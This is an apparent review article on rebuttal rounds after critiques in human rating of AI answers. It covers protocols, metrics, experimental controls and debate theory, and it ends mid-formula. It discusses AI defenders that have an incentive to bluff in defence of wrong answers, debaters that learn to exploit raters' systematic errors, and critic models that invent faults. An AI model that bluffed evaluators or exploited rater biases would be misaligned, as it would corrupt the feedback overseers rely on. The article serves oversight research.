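# Rebuttal rounds after critiques in human evaluation of model outputs

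## What a rebuttal round is and why raters might need one

In a rebuttal round, a defender replies to a critique of an AI model's answer before a human rater decides whether the answer is good. Some evaluation schemes show the rater such a critique, in which a critic (another person or another model) explains what is wrong with the answer. The defender is either the model that produced the answer or someone assigned to speak for it. Rebuttal rounds are part of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to help people judge work they could not reliably check alone.

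In an invented example, a user asks for a Python function that averages a list of temperature readings and returns `None` if the list is empty. The model's function opens with `if not readings: return None` and then divides the sum of the readings by their number. This is correct, because Python treats `not readings` as true when the list is empty. A rater who knows a little Python is about to mark it as good. A critic then writes that the function never checks the length of the list, so an empty list will make it divide by zero and crash. Division by zero is a common fault in such code, and the rater finds no length check, so the rater marks the answer down. A defender replies that the first line already handles an empty list, and invites the rater to run the function on one. The rater gets `None` and marks the answer as good.

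Now suppose the first line had been `if readings is None: return None`, which catches a missing list but not an empty one. The same critique would then be correct. The defender could still reply that the first line handles an empty list, and a rater who doesn't run the code may go back to accepting a function that crashes. The value of a rebuttal round depends on how often raters can tell a correct rebuttal from a false one.

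### Ratings as training data, and the case for critiques

A rater's verdict affects more than the single answer because developers train models on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people rate or rank several sampled outputs for each prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjusts the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. If raters keep making the same mistake, the original model learns to produce outputs that score well because of it.

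Researchers introduced critiques to help raters find faults they would otherwise miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of a text. They then asked paid labelers to list the faults in a summary, either unaided or with eight model-written critiques. For some of the summaries, the team had asked the human writers to hide a flaw. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without.

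Labelers also gave lower ratings when they had critiques, with the average for model-written summaries dropping from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. They may have been noticing real faults or accepting bad objections to good summaries, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish these explanations from the ratings alone. They therefore asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge each critique. The writers accepted 71 percent of the critiques from assisted labelers and 73 percent from unassisted ones, so assistance did not make labelers noticeably less discerning. But every summary in that check had a planted flaw, so the check did not cover good summaries, and the critique model would produce an objection even to a perfect one.

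Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the method to computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT, which caught more of the bugs the team had planted than paid human reviewers did, but also invented bugs more often. When reviewers edited a CriticGPT draft, they often deleted its comments, and the finished critiques contained fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT's own, but more than critiques written by people working alone. So some false objections got past reviewers who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about fifty minutes on an unaided critique.

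The same team ran its critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating to a similar degree for only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that the first raters missed. That probably explains much of it, but the critic also selected which answers went back for review, and the comparison includes no independent check on whether each lower rating was deserved. The 24 percent would also include any cases where an unsound critique persuaded the second rater.

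People can disagree about how much harm a wrongly lowered rating does. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) consider it the lesser error, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is good enough, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. That seems fair for scattered mistakes. But if critics keep objecting to the same kind of good answer, training would steer the model away from it, and McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

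### How far a wrong opinion can pull a rater

In the clearest recent measurement, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) asked crowdworkers to judge the accuracy of single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. One group worked alone, and others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The figures below cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5 percent of the time.

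| What the rater saw | Rater accuracy when the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (worked back from the other figures) | 69.8% |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | no significant change | no significant change | 64.9% |

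When raters saw the full argument, they did worse than chance on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, even though the instructions and the display both warned that the material could mislead. In a later wave with more practised raters, those who also saw the fact-checker's confidence were less accurate overall than unassisted raters. Quoted evidence without a conclusion helped when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

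A verdict of this sort is similar to a critique, but the main analysis combines cases where a false sentence was judged true with cases where a true sentence was judged false. Only the second kind resembles the Python example. Other work points the same way, though less directly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment from 2025 with 410 annotators, people readily adopted labels that a language model suggested for subjective tasks, and reported more confidence in their work. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have drawn the ratings together, but four ratings of one paper are too few to tell.

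None of these experiments gave raters a set of answers known to be correct, each paired with a critique known to be unsound. The case for a rebuttal round is therefore an inference from two findings, that raters accept some of the faults a critic invents and that a wrong conclusion given with reasons greatly changes their judgments.

### The protocols: A, AB, ABA and longer exchanges

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) call the answer's author Alice and the critic Bob. They write each protocol as the order of Alice's and Bob's turns, which makes the protocols easy to compare. In their experiments, each sequence ends with a model judge, a language model that decides in the rater's place.

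- **A.** Alice answers the question. The rater reads the question and the answer, and decides.
- **AB.** Bob reads the question and Alice's answer and writes a critique. The rater decides after reading both.
- **ABA.** Alice reads Bob's critique and writes a rebuttal. The rater decides after reading the answer, the critique and the rebuttal.

Longer exchanges continue the pattern. In ABAB the critic answers the rebuttal, and so gets the last word back.

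The letters leave much unsettled, including who should defend the answer. In Kenton and colleagues' scheme, the answer's author, Alice, also writes the rebuttal. Alice's reward for both is the share of the judge's votes that go to Alice, and Bob receives the rest. Alice therefore gains whenever the judge accepts the answer, right or wrong, and has an incentive to defend a bad one. An outside defender who didn't receive that reward would have less reason to bluff, but might not know why the author took a particular step.

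A protocol may also allow the defender to concede. Elasky and colleagues do not let participants change sides once the exchange has begun. If defenders can concede and have some reason to, the rater can learn something from a firm reply, because a defender of a flawed answer might have conceded. If they must defend the answer regardless, the rater can learn only from the content of the reply. The critic's instructions raise the same issue. Kenton and colleagues tried telling the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, and also tried telling it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. A critic given the second instruction will routinely attack good answers, so the rater has to deal with more unsound critiques, and the defender has more that it can honestly rebut.

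In early training runs without a length limit, the critiques in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the model judge favoured long text. The team then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. The limits kept the contest balanced but left the critic too little room for a careful explanation. They constrain a defender in the same way, since a defender may need a hundred words to show that the third step of a proof holds after a critic has asserted in ten that it fails.

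Finally, a rebuttal round may let the rater ask questions. In the Python example, a rater could ask the defender which line handles an empty list, then check that line. Elasky and colleagues left questions out after finding no significant effect on accuracy in a preliminary test, but their judges were models, and questions may be more useful to a confused person.

### Debate, consultancy and the order of turns

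In a debate, two parties argue against each other before a judge. In one common form, each argues for a different answer to the same question. AB and ABA are debates over a single answer, which the critic can attack without offering a better one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, where one adviser argues for an answer unopposed. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy, in which the adviser defends an answer it produced itself. In some earlier experiments, the adviser had to argue for an assigned answer even when it was false, which could make consultancy look worse than it needs to.

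Consultancy and ABA can both end with a speech in favour of the answer, but in ABA that speech follows an objection, and the rater can see whether it answers the objection. Comparing ABA with AB isolates the effect of the reply, whereas comparing ABA with consultancy changes both whether there is a critic and what the final speech says.

Turns can be sequential or simultaneous. In ABA, which is sequential, the defender reads the critique before replying and speaks last. With simultaneous turns, both sides write without seeing each other's current turn, so neither can rebut the other if there is only one turn. The experiment by Jain and colleagues presented two opposed outputs in this way, and the rater had to find the point of conflict unaided. With two or more simultaneous turns, as in the debates of Elasky and colleagues, each side can answer what the other wrote in the previous turn, and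 neither speaks last.

### Three things a reply might do

The hope is that a reply gives the rater information that favours the truth. For example, someone defending a good answer can point to the line of code that settles the dispute, which someone defending a bad answer can't do. This assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, and that people can assess a dispute better than they can assess the original problem.

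There is some evidence for that second requirement. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates answer multiple-choice questions, either directly or after reading other people's work. On school mathematics, annotators were right 66 percent of the time when they solved the problem themselves, 83 percent when they compared two other people's solutions, and 91 percent when they also had two critiques of those solutions. Part of the gain comes from having more work to draw on, since a majority vote among five separate solutions already reached 82 percent. The annotators were also judging attempts to get the answer right, with nobody defending a position, which is easier than judging between two parties who each want to win.

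The rival hypothesis is that raters tend to side with whoever spoke last, because the defender's rebuttal is fresh in their minds and nobody has answered it. If this last-speaker effect dominates, the rater accepts both versions of the Python function, and the protocol has only replaced wrong rejections of good answers with wrong acceptances of bad ones. To tell the hypotheses apart, experimenters need answers whose correctness they know in advance, so that they can count restorations (returns to a correct acceptance) separately from relapses (returns to a wrong one).

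The reply may also change very little. A rater may have already decided by the time it arrives, or may stop reading. Jain and colleagues suspected this in their two-sided condition, which gave raters twice as much text as the next longest condition and did not change their accuracy. Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of rebuttals with model judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. When they removed the rebuttal speeches and kept the critic's opening statement, the judges' performance did not measurably change.

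## How to tell a restored judgement from a last-speaker effect

To measure a rebuttal's effect, experimenters need three verdicts from the same rater: one on the answer alone, one after the critique and one after the rebuttal. They also need to know in advance which answers are right and which critiques are sound. A single verdict at the end can't show that the rebuttal restored a good judgement, because the rater may have ignored the critique.

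The most useful cases pair a right answer with an unsound critique, or a wrong answer with a sound one, like the two versions of the Python function. Other pairings also occur and need separate counts. A critique of a right answer can be sound if the answer rests on a faulty step. Kenton and colleagues told their model judge to decide on the final answer alone, and they point out that a judge who finds a flawed step may have to work out the answer independently. A critique of a wrong answer can also be unsound. For example, the critic of the crashing function might overlook the empty list and complain, wrongly, that Python can't add decimal numbers. The defender can truthfully refute this, and the rater may then accept the function even though it crashes.

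### Restoration and relapse as conditional probabilities

Only raters who first accepted an answer and then rejected it after the critique can show restoration or relapse, so the rates count those raters alone:

- **Restoration rate** = P(accept after the rebuttal | right answer, unsound critique, accepted before the critique, rejected after it)
- **Relapse rate** = P(accept after the rebuttal | wrong answer, sound critique, accepted before the critique, rejected after it)

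Some raters still accept a right answer after reading an unsound critique of it. This is warranted resistance, and its rate is the share of raters who accepted the answer before the critique and still accept it afterwards.

The restoration rate should be well above the relapse rate if rebuttals help raters find the truth, and about equal to it if raters simply follow the last speaker.

Researchers who study how people use AI advice already split their results in this way. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients, saw an AI tool's diagnosis, and could then revise their own. The researchers calculated how often people kept a correct diagnosis when the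 tool was wrong, and how often people adopted the tool's diagnosis when it was right and their own was wrong.

Each participant used two tools, and each tool was right in exactly half of the cases shown. One was trained on balanced data and the other on data in which dengue fever was heavily over-represented. People kept their correct diagnoses 75 percent of the time on average with the dengue-heavy tool, against 58 percent with the balanced one. But they adopted the dengue-heavy tool's correct advice only 12 percent of the time, against 55 percent for the balanced tool, so they were mostly ignoring it rather than judging its advice better. Similarly, a rater who ignores every rebuttal will never relapse into a wrong answer but will also never return to a right one.

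A pooled figure would hide the difference between good and bad switches. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, and reports it alongside separate measures for good and bad switches. In work on language models, *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise count changes away from a correct answer separately from changes that correct a wrong one.

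### A worked example

Suppose 200 raters each judge one answer. Half see a right answer with an unsound critique, and the other half see a wrong answer with a sound critique.

| | Before the critique | After the critique | After the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 100 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | 60 | 25 | 45 |
| Correct verdicts, of 200 | 120 (60%) | 125 (62.5%) | 125 (62.5%) |

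The rebuttal raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same 20, so it moved raters towards the defender without changing accuracy. An experimenter who tested only right answers would see acceptance recover from 50 to 70 and wrongly conclude that the rebuttal worked. If acceptance of wrong answers had risen from 25 to just 30, 140 verdicts, or 70 percent, would have been correct, and the rebuttal would have helped.

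These totals do not determine the restoration and relapse rates. In the simplest case, the critique only turns raters against an answer, and the rebuttal changes the minds only of those raters. Restoration is then 20 out of 30, or 67 percent, and relapse is 20 out of 35, or 57 percent. The relapse rate is lower because the sound critiques had turned more raters, but the rebuttal added as many acceptances of wrong answers as of right ones. The 70 final acceptances of right answers could also come from the 50 raters who accepted the answer throughout and 20 who had rejected it from the start, which would make the restoration rate zero. Experimenters therefore need each rater's sequence of verdicts as well as the totals.

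### The base-rate trap

The example has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but a capable model may be right most of the time. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that raters accept, and b the share of wrong answers that they accept. Raters are correct when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, so

accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b).

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, describe accuracy in these terms, as an average of the two success rates weighted by how common each class is. Now suppose the rebuttal raises acceptance of right answers by g and acceptance of wrong answers by h. The new accuracy is p(a + g) + (1 − p)(1 − b − h), and subtracting the old accuracy leaves

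change in accuracy = pg − (1 − p)h.

If g and h are both 0.2 and 80 percent of the answers are right, accuracy rises by 0.16 − 0.04, or 12 percentage points. It rises because the rebuttal has made raters more willing to accept answers in general, and most of the answers are right. Raters have not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When 20 percent of the answers are right, the same rebuttal lowers accuracy by 12 points.

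A rebuttal can raise accuracy even if it increases acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. When 80 percent of answers are right, accuracy rises as long as the increase for wrong answers is less than four times the increase for right ones. A rebuttal that adds 5 percentage points to the acceptance of right answers and 15 to the acceptance of wrong ones, for example, raises accuracy by one point. A rater who accepted every answer without reading it would be 80 percent accurate.

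The mix of right and wrong answers that the judge sees affects comparisons over time as well as between studies. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the model's accuracy rose from below 67 percent to about 75 percent, so this mix changed throughout.

The formula treats g and h as fixed, but they may depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* describes earlier research in which people who saw mostly true items were more likely to mistake false ones for true. Raters who are used to good answers may likewise be quicker to believe a defender. An experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers gives a clean comparison, but its values of g and h might not hold when most answers are good.

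### Measures that use both kinds of error

The simplest remedy is to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. For a single figure, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. The calculation starts from four counts: right answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and right answers rejected (FN). Then

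MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The MCC equals 1 when every verdict is correct, 0 when the verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. In the worked example, the counts after the rebuttal are TP = 70, TN = 55, FP = 45 and FN = 30, which gives an MCC of 0.25, compared with 0.26 after the critique. If raters had accepted only 30 wrong answers after the rebuttal instead of 45, the MCC would have been 0.40.

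The next table applies the acceptance rates from the worked example to different mixes of answers.

| Share of answers that are right | Accuracy after critique | Accuracy after rebuttal | MCC after critique | MCC after rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 58% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 55% | 67% | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Accuracy changes by 12 points in either direction, while the MCC changes only slightly. Baygin and colleagues still class the MCC among the measures that change with the mix of cases. The MCC is also undefined when a rater accepts every answer or rejects every answer, because its denominator is then zero. That could easily happen with a rater who judges only a few answers.

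Youden's J avoids these problems. For a rater, it is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, or a − b, so the rebuttal changes it by g − h, whatever p is. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing human or model judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In one of its cases, 8.3 percent of 1,000 responses were violations. A judge that caught 57 percent of the violations had higher accuracy than one that caught 76 percent, because it raised fewer false alarms on the many acceptable responses.

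Collot and colleagues also show that J determines how well ratings preserve a difference between two models. In the worked example, J is 0.25 both before and after the rebuttal, so if one model gives 10 percentage points more right answers than another, raters will accept only 2.5 points more of its answers. If raters had accepted 30 wrong answers instead of 45, J would be 0.40 and the difference would be 4 points. A developer who trains on the ratings gets a stronger signal only if J rises.

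Statisticians disagree about which measure to prefer. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) argue for the MCC in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, and Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, stress that it is high only when all four counts are good. J does not measure the share of accepted answers that are right, which depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. When 80 percent of answers are right, the rebuttal in the example raises accuracy by 12 points but lowers the share of accepted answers that are right from 89 to 86 percent. g − h seems the most direct measure of whether a rebuttal discriminates, and the MCC is useful alongside it for comparison with Kenton and colleagues. A reader can calculate both if a study reports the two acceptance rates at each stage and the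 share of answers that are right.

Even g − h can mislead when acceptance is already close to 100 percent. If raters accept 95 percent of right answers after the critique, a rebuttal can add at most 5 points there, but it may add 20 points for wrong answers. A general push towards acceptance would then look as if it had made raters worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experimenters can reduce this problem by asking for a rating on a scale, say from 1 to 7, instead of a yes or no. They can then calculate the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and it stays the same if every rating moves up without changing the order of the answers.

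Research on misinformation shows how much this distinction can matter. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards, and took this as a sign that the game worked. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that a later reanalysis with ROC curves found, in all but two cases, that players had become more sceptical of all headlines, including true ones, and no better at telling them apart. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* adds that the choice of items alone can make such a shift look like a benefit. A study of rebuttals that used only good answers with bad critiques could make the opposite mistake and count greater trust in the defender as better judgement.

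### Controls for time, length, order and repeated questions

Some raters change their minds without reading anything new. Suppose that after the critique, raters are so unsure that each verdict is a fresh guess, and they accept right answers half of the time and wrong answers a quarter of the time. If the experimenters ask again without showing them a rebuttal, 50 percent of those who had rejected a right answer will now accept it (the restoration rate), and 25 percent of those who had rejected a wrong answer will now accept it (the relapse rate). The total numbers of right and wrong answers accepted would still stay the same.

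A comparison group should therefore reread the answer and the critique for as long as the others spend on the rebuttal, then give another verdict without seeing the rebuttal. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) had a similar group, which judged twice with the source text and extracts from it but no arguments. Being asked again may itself suggest that the earlier verdict was wrong. In a small test in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned four of 20 correct answers when asked only "Are you sure?"

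Another group should read neutral text of the same length as the rebuttal, such as a general description of how Python handles lists. If acceptance rises as much as it does after a rebuttal, the cause may be the delay, the fading memory of the critique, or the impression that the defender had plenty to say. Experimenters can also vary the length of the rebuttal. *Who Flips?* (2026) does this with counter-arguments shown to language models, changing the number of sentences while keeping the question, the model and the wrong option the same.

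An evaluation should measure the effect of speaking last by showing some raters a final turn from the critic, which turns ABA into ABAB. If raters follow the last speaker, acceptance will fall again for right and wrong answers alike. If they judge the arguments, another objection should have little effect once the defender of the correct Python function has pointed to the line that handles an empty list, but a sound reply to a false rebuttal should lead them to reject the faulty function again. ABAB also gives each side two turns. In ABA the defender has two and the critic one, so raters might favour the defender because it said more rather than because it spoke last.

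A defence written without seeing the critique helps to separate these explanations. It can make a good case for the answer but cannot respond to the particular objection, so a real rebuttal should do better if responding matters. Because the defence doesn't refer to the critique, experimenters can also show it before the critique to some raters and after it to others. Any difference between those groups comes from the order alone. They can't do this with a real rebuttal, which makes little sense before the objection it answers. Kenton and colleagues told their model judge to ignore who spoke last, but experimenters still need to measure whether the order had an effect. Jain and colleagues' raters also had warnings and still followed wrong verdicts.

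Asking for three verdicts may also affect the last one. Raters who have rejected an answer may be reluctant to reverse their verdict, or may take the repeated question as a hint that they should. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts before and after a debate, which makes individual changes visible but carries this risk. A separate group should see the answer, the critique and the rebuttal and give only one final rating, as raters do in ordinary labelling work. If its acceptance rates match the final rates of the group that judged three times, the repeated questions probably did little harm.

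Experimenters should assign answers to these groups at random, so that no group gets the easier ones. One of the two exceptions in the *Bad News* reanalysis came from a study that used different headlines before and after the game, always in the same order. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 people, half of whom saw the two sets of headlines in the opposite order. They found no significant change in discrimination or general scepticism.

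### How many verdicts a study needs

A test with a few dozen raters can easily miss a difference between restoration and relapse. Suppose the true rates are 60 and 40 percent, and the experimenters want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6] / 0.2² ≈ 95.

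The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The 95 refers to overturned verdicts, not raters. In the worked example, unsound critiques overturned 30 of every 100 verdicts on right answers, and sound critiques overturned 35 of every 100 on wrong answers. To get 95 overturned verdicts of each kind, the study would need about 317 verdicts on right answers and 272 on wrong ones, or 589 in total. If the true rates were 55 and 45 percent, it would need about 2,400 in total.

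That assumes a different rater and a different answer each time. If ten people judge the same answer, their verdicts will tend to agree because they all read the same rebuttal. With about three overturned verdicts per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the total grows by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4, to more than 800. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their analysis, where treating several attempts at one question as independent made the results look more certain than they were.

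To show that a rebuttal separates right answers from wrong ones by 20 points more than a second look does, a study needs four groups instead of the two it would need without the second-look control, and twice as many overturned verdicts in each group. The total is roughly 2,400 verdicts, even if each answer is used only once. Experimenters must also test directly whether acceptance rises more for right answers than for wrong ones. A significant rise for right answers and a non-significant rise for wrong ones do not show that the rises differ, particularly if the study included fewer wrong answers.

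## What theory predicts about a reply to a critique

A study that needs thousands of verdicts should start with a clear prediction about whether moving from AB to ABA will raise acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. Game theory, formal logic and the psychology of belief each imply an answer, although most of the researchers were studying other questions. The answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about what a rater can check.

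### Debate as a game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in a zero-sum game in front of a human judge. The proposal depends on their claim that, in such a game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, so training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues do not claim to have proved this, and say that experiments must decide whether it holds in any particular setting.

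Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided after Alice's second turn would pick Alaska because of a problem that Bob could have solved. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate run until one side gives up trying to change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt certain earlier. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still reverses that opinion at the end of the debate, the method is not working. ABA stops after the rebuttal whether or not the critic has a good answer to it.

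To show why more turns should help, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Applied to the protocols here, their analysis gives the following results.

| Exchange | When the answer wins | Class of questions the judge can settle |
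|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge can work out that it is right | P |
| A | Alice has an argument that convinces the judge | NP |
| AB | Alice has an argument that convinces the judge whatever Bob writes | Σ₂P |
| ABA | Alice has an argument and, for every critique, a rebuttal that convinces the judge | Σ₃P |
| Number of turns grows with the question | Alice can always find a winning next move | PSPACE |

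P contains the problems the program can solve by itself. NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check, such as sudoku, where it can check a completed grid. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Each class includes the ones above it in the table. Most computer scientists believe each is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

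Irving and colleagues illustrate the largest class with a debate over how many primes there are up to some limit, say a billion. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks the quarter he thinks is miscounted, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime.

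ABA allows a single step of this kind, so the rater must be able to check the rebuttal directly. In AB, nobody answers the critique, so the rater will accept a right answer only if they can detect a false objection without help. In ABA, the rater can use the critique toaid their judgement of the rebuttal, but they must still detect a false defence themselves to reject a wrong answer, because the critic doesn't reply again. The game-theoretic case for ABA is therefore strongest when false rebuttals are easier to detect than false critiques.

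That may often be true, because each turn can narrow the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer who claims that a function in a large program returns the wrong value for one input. The programmer traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a software library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the program, but a rater who stopped at the documentation might side with the wrong party.

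A perfect defender never does worse for having a rebuttal, because it can leave the turn blank if the rater doesn't treat silence as an admission. With such a defender, moving from AB to ABA can't lower acceptance, and may raise it for wrong answers as well as right ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* about sequential debates, where nobody can refute the final message, and found that a model judge was biased towards the second speaker.

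Irving and colleagues tested the debate game on images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, three each, to a small image classifier that acted as the judge. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels, but the honest player won 88.9 percent of debates when the liar had to name its digit in advance. Under that rule, the honest player won 90.4 percent of the time when it moved last and 87.4 percent when it moved first. When the liar could adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed, the honest player won 81.5 percent of the time moving last and 67.4 percent moving first. Holding a debater to a definite claim seems to make the last move less valuable, so a protocol might require the defender to say exactly which part of the critique is wrong. However,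 the players could reveal only real pixels, whereas a defender writing text can invent evidence.

### What the truth advantage requires of raters

When people are the judges, the truth advantage requires them to do more than check a final statement. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. A rater who has decided that an answer is wrong may therefore dismiss a correct rebuttal. Raters must also follow the unfamiliar rule that a debater wins by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one.

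Under the original scheme, judges also had to vote against any debater caught in a lie, which makes bluffing risky. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) relaxed this rule for its human debates. Without an automatic loss for lying, a defender can bluff about one point and still win on another.

The truth advantage can also fail outright. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which models debate mathematically, warns that a compelling lie can defeat the correct answer when misleading arguments are available. Raters' consistent mistakes are especially dangerous because a debater can learn to exploit them. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues cites a theoretical analysis by Voudouris and colleagues in which judges' systematic errors let dishonest debaters win, though a diverse jury may reduce the risk.

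Scoring affects how much a defender bluffs. Under win-or-lose scoring, a defender that would otherwise lose to a sound critique risks nothing by trying a false rebuttal. Irving and colleagues suggest a graded score instead, so that a desperate reply would usually lower the defender's score. They also consider using a separate agent for each turn, so that the answer's author would not write the rebuttal. The human judge would then have to score each message individually, which may be much harder than deciding who won overall.

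### Reinstatement

In the holiday debate, an argument that had lost could recover once the objection to it failed. Researchers in formal argumentation call this reinstatement. The standard framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, starts with a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. An argument stands if it has no attackers or if all of them have fallen, and it falls if any standing argument attacks it.

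For the Python function, ABA produces a chain of three arguments:

- **The answer's claim:** the function handles an empty list correctly.
- **The critique, which attacks the claim:** an empty list makes the function divide by zero.
- **The rebuttal, which attacks the critique:** the first line returns `None` before the division.

The evaluation starts at the end of the chain. Nothing attacks the rebuttal, so it stands and the critique falls. The critique was the only attack on the claim, so the claim stands again. The claim would fall under AB, where the chain ends with the critique, and under ABAB, where a fourth argument defeats the rebuttal.

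In a chain like this the last argument always wins, as it would with a rater who sided with whoever spoke last. The framework takes the attacks as given, so it can't be used to check whether a particular attack succeeds. With the faulty version of the function, the same rebuttal fails to defeat the critique and the claim should stay rejected, but only a rater who can tell whether an attack succeeds would reject it.

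The pattern of attacks matters as well as the number of turns. Suppose the critic also objects, correctly, that the function ignores the last reading in the list. In Dung's framework, refuting the complaint about empty lists does not answer this second objection, so the claim is still defeated. Under the rule in Irving and colleagues' debates, the defender would win by refuting either complaint. That rule discourages critics from adding bad objections to a sound critique, but a rater who applied it here would accept a faulty function. Dung's framework seems better suited to rating a single answer, but it requires the defender to answer every objection, which may be impossible in 50 words.

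A flat denial is weaker than a reply that points to evidence. If the critic says the function crashes and the defender says it doesn't, the two arguments attack each other. In the most cautious version of the framework, neither argument is accepted or rejected, so the claim stays undecided. Pointing to the line of code settles the dispute because the critic has no good argument against it.

The basic framework has no degrees of belief. A critique that has been successfully rebutted has no weight, so the rater should return fully to the original judgement. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, and a different theory gives a reason to expect that they might return only partway or go past it.

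### Belief adjustment

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1992 that people hold a current belief and adjust it as each new piece of evidence arrives. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes their formula for judging a single claim:

new belief = old belief + w × (s − R).

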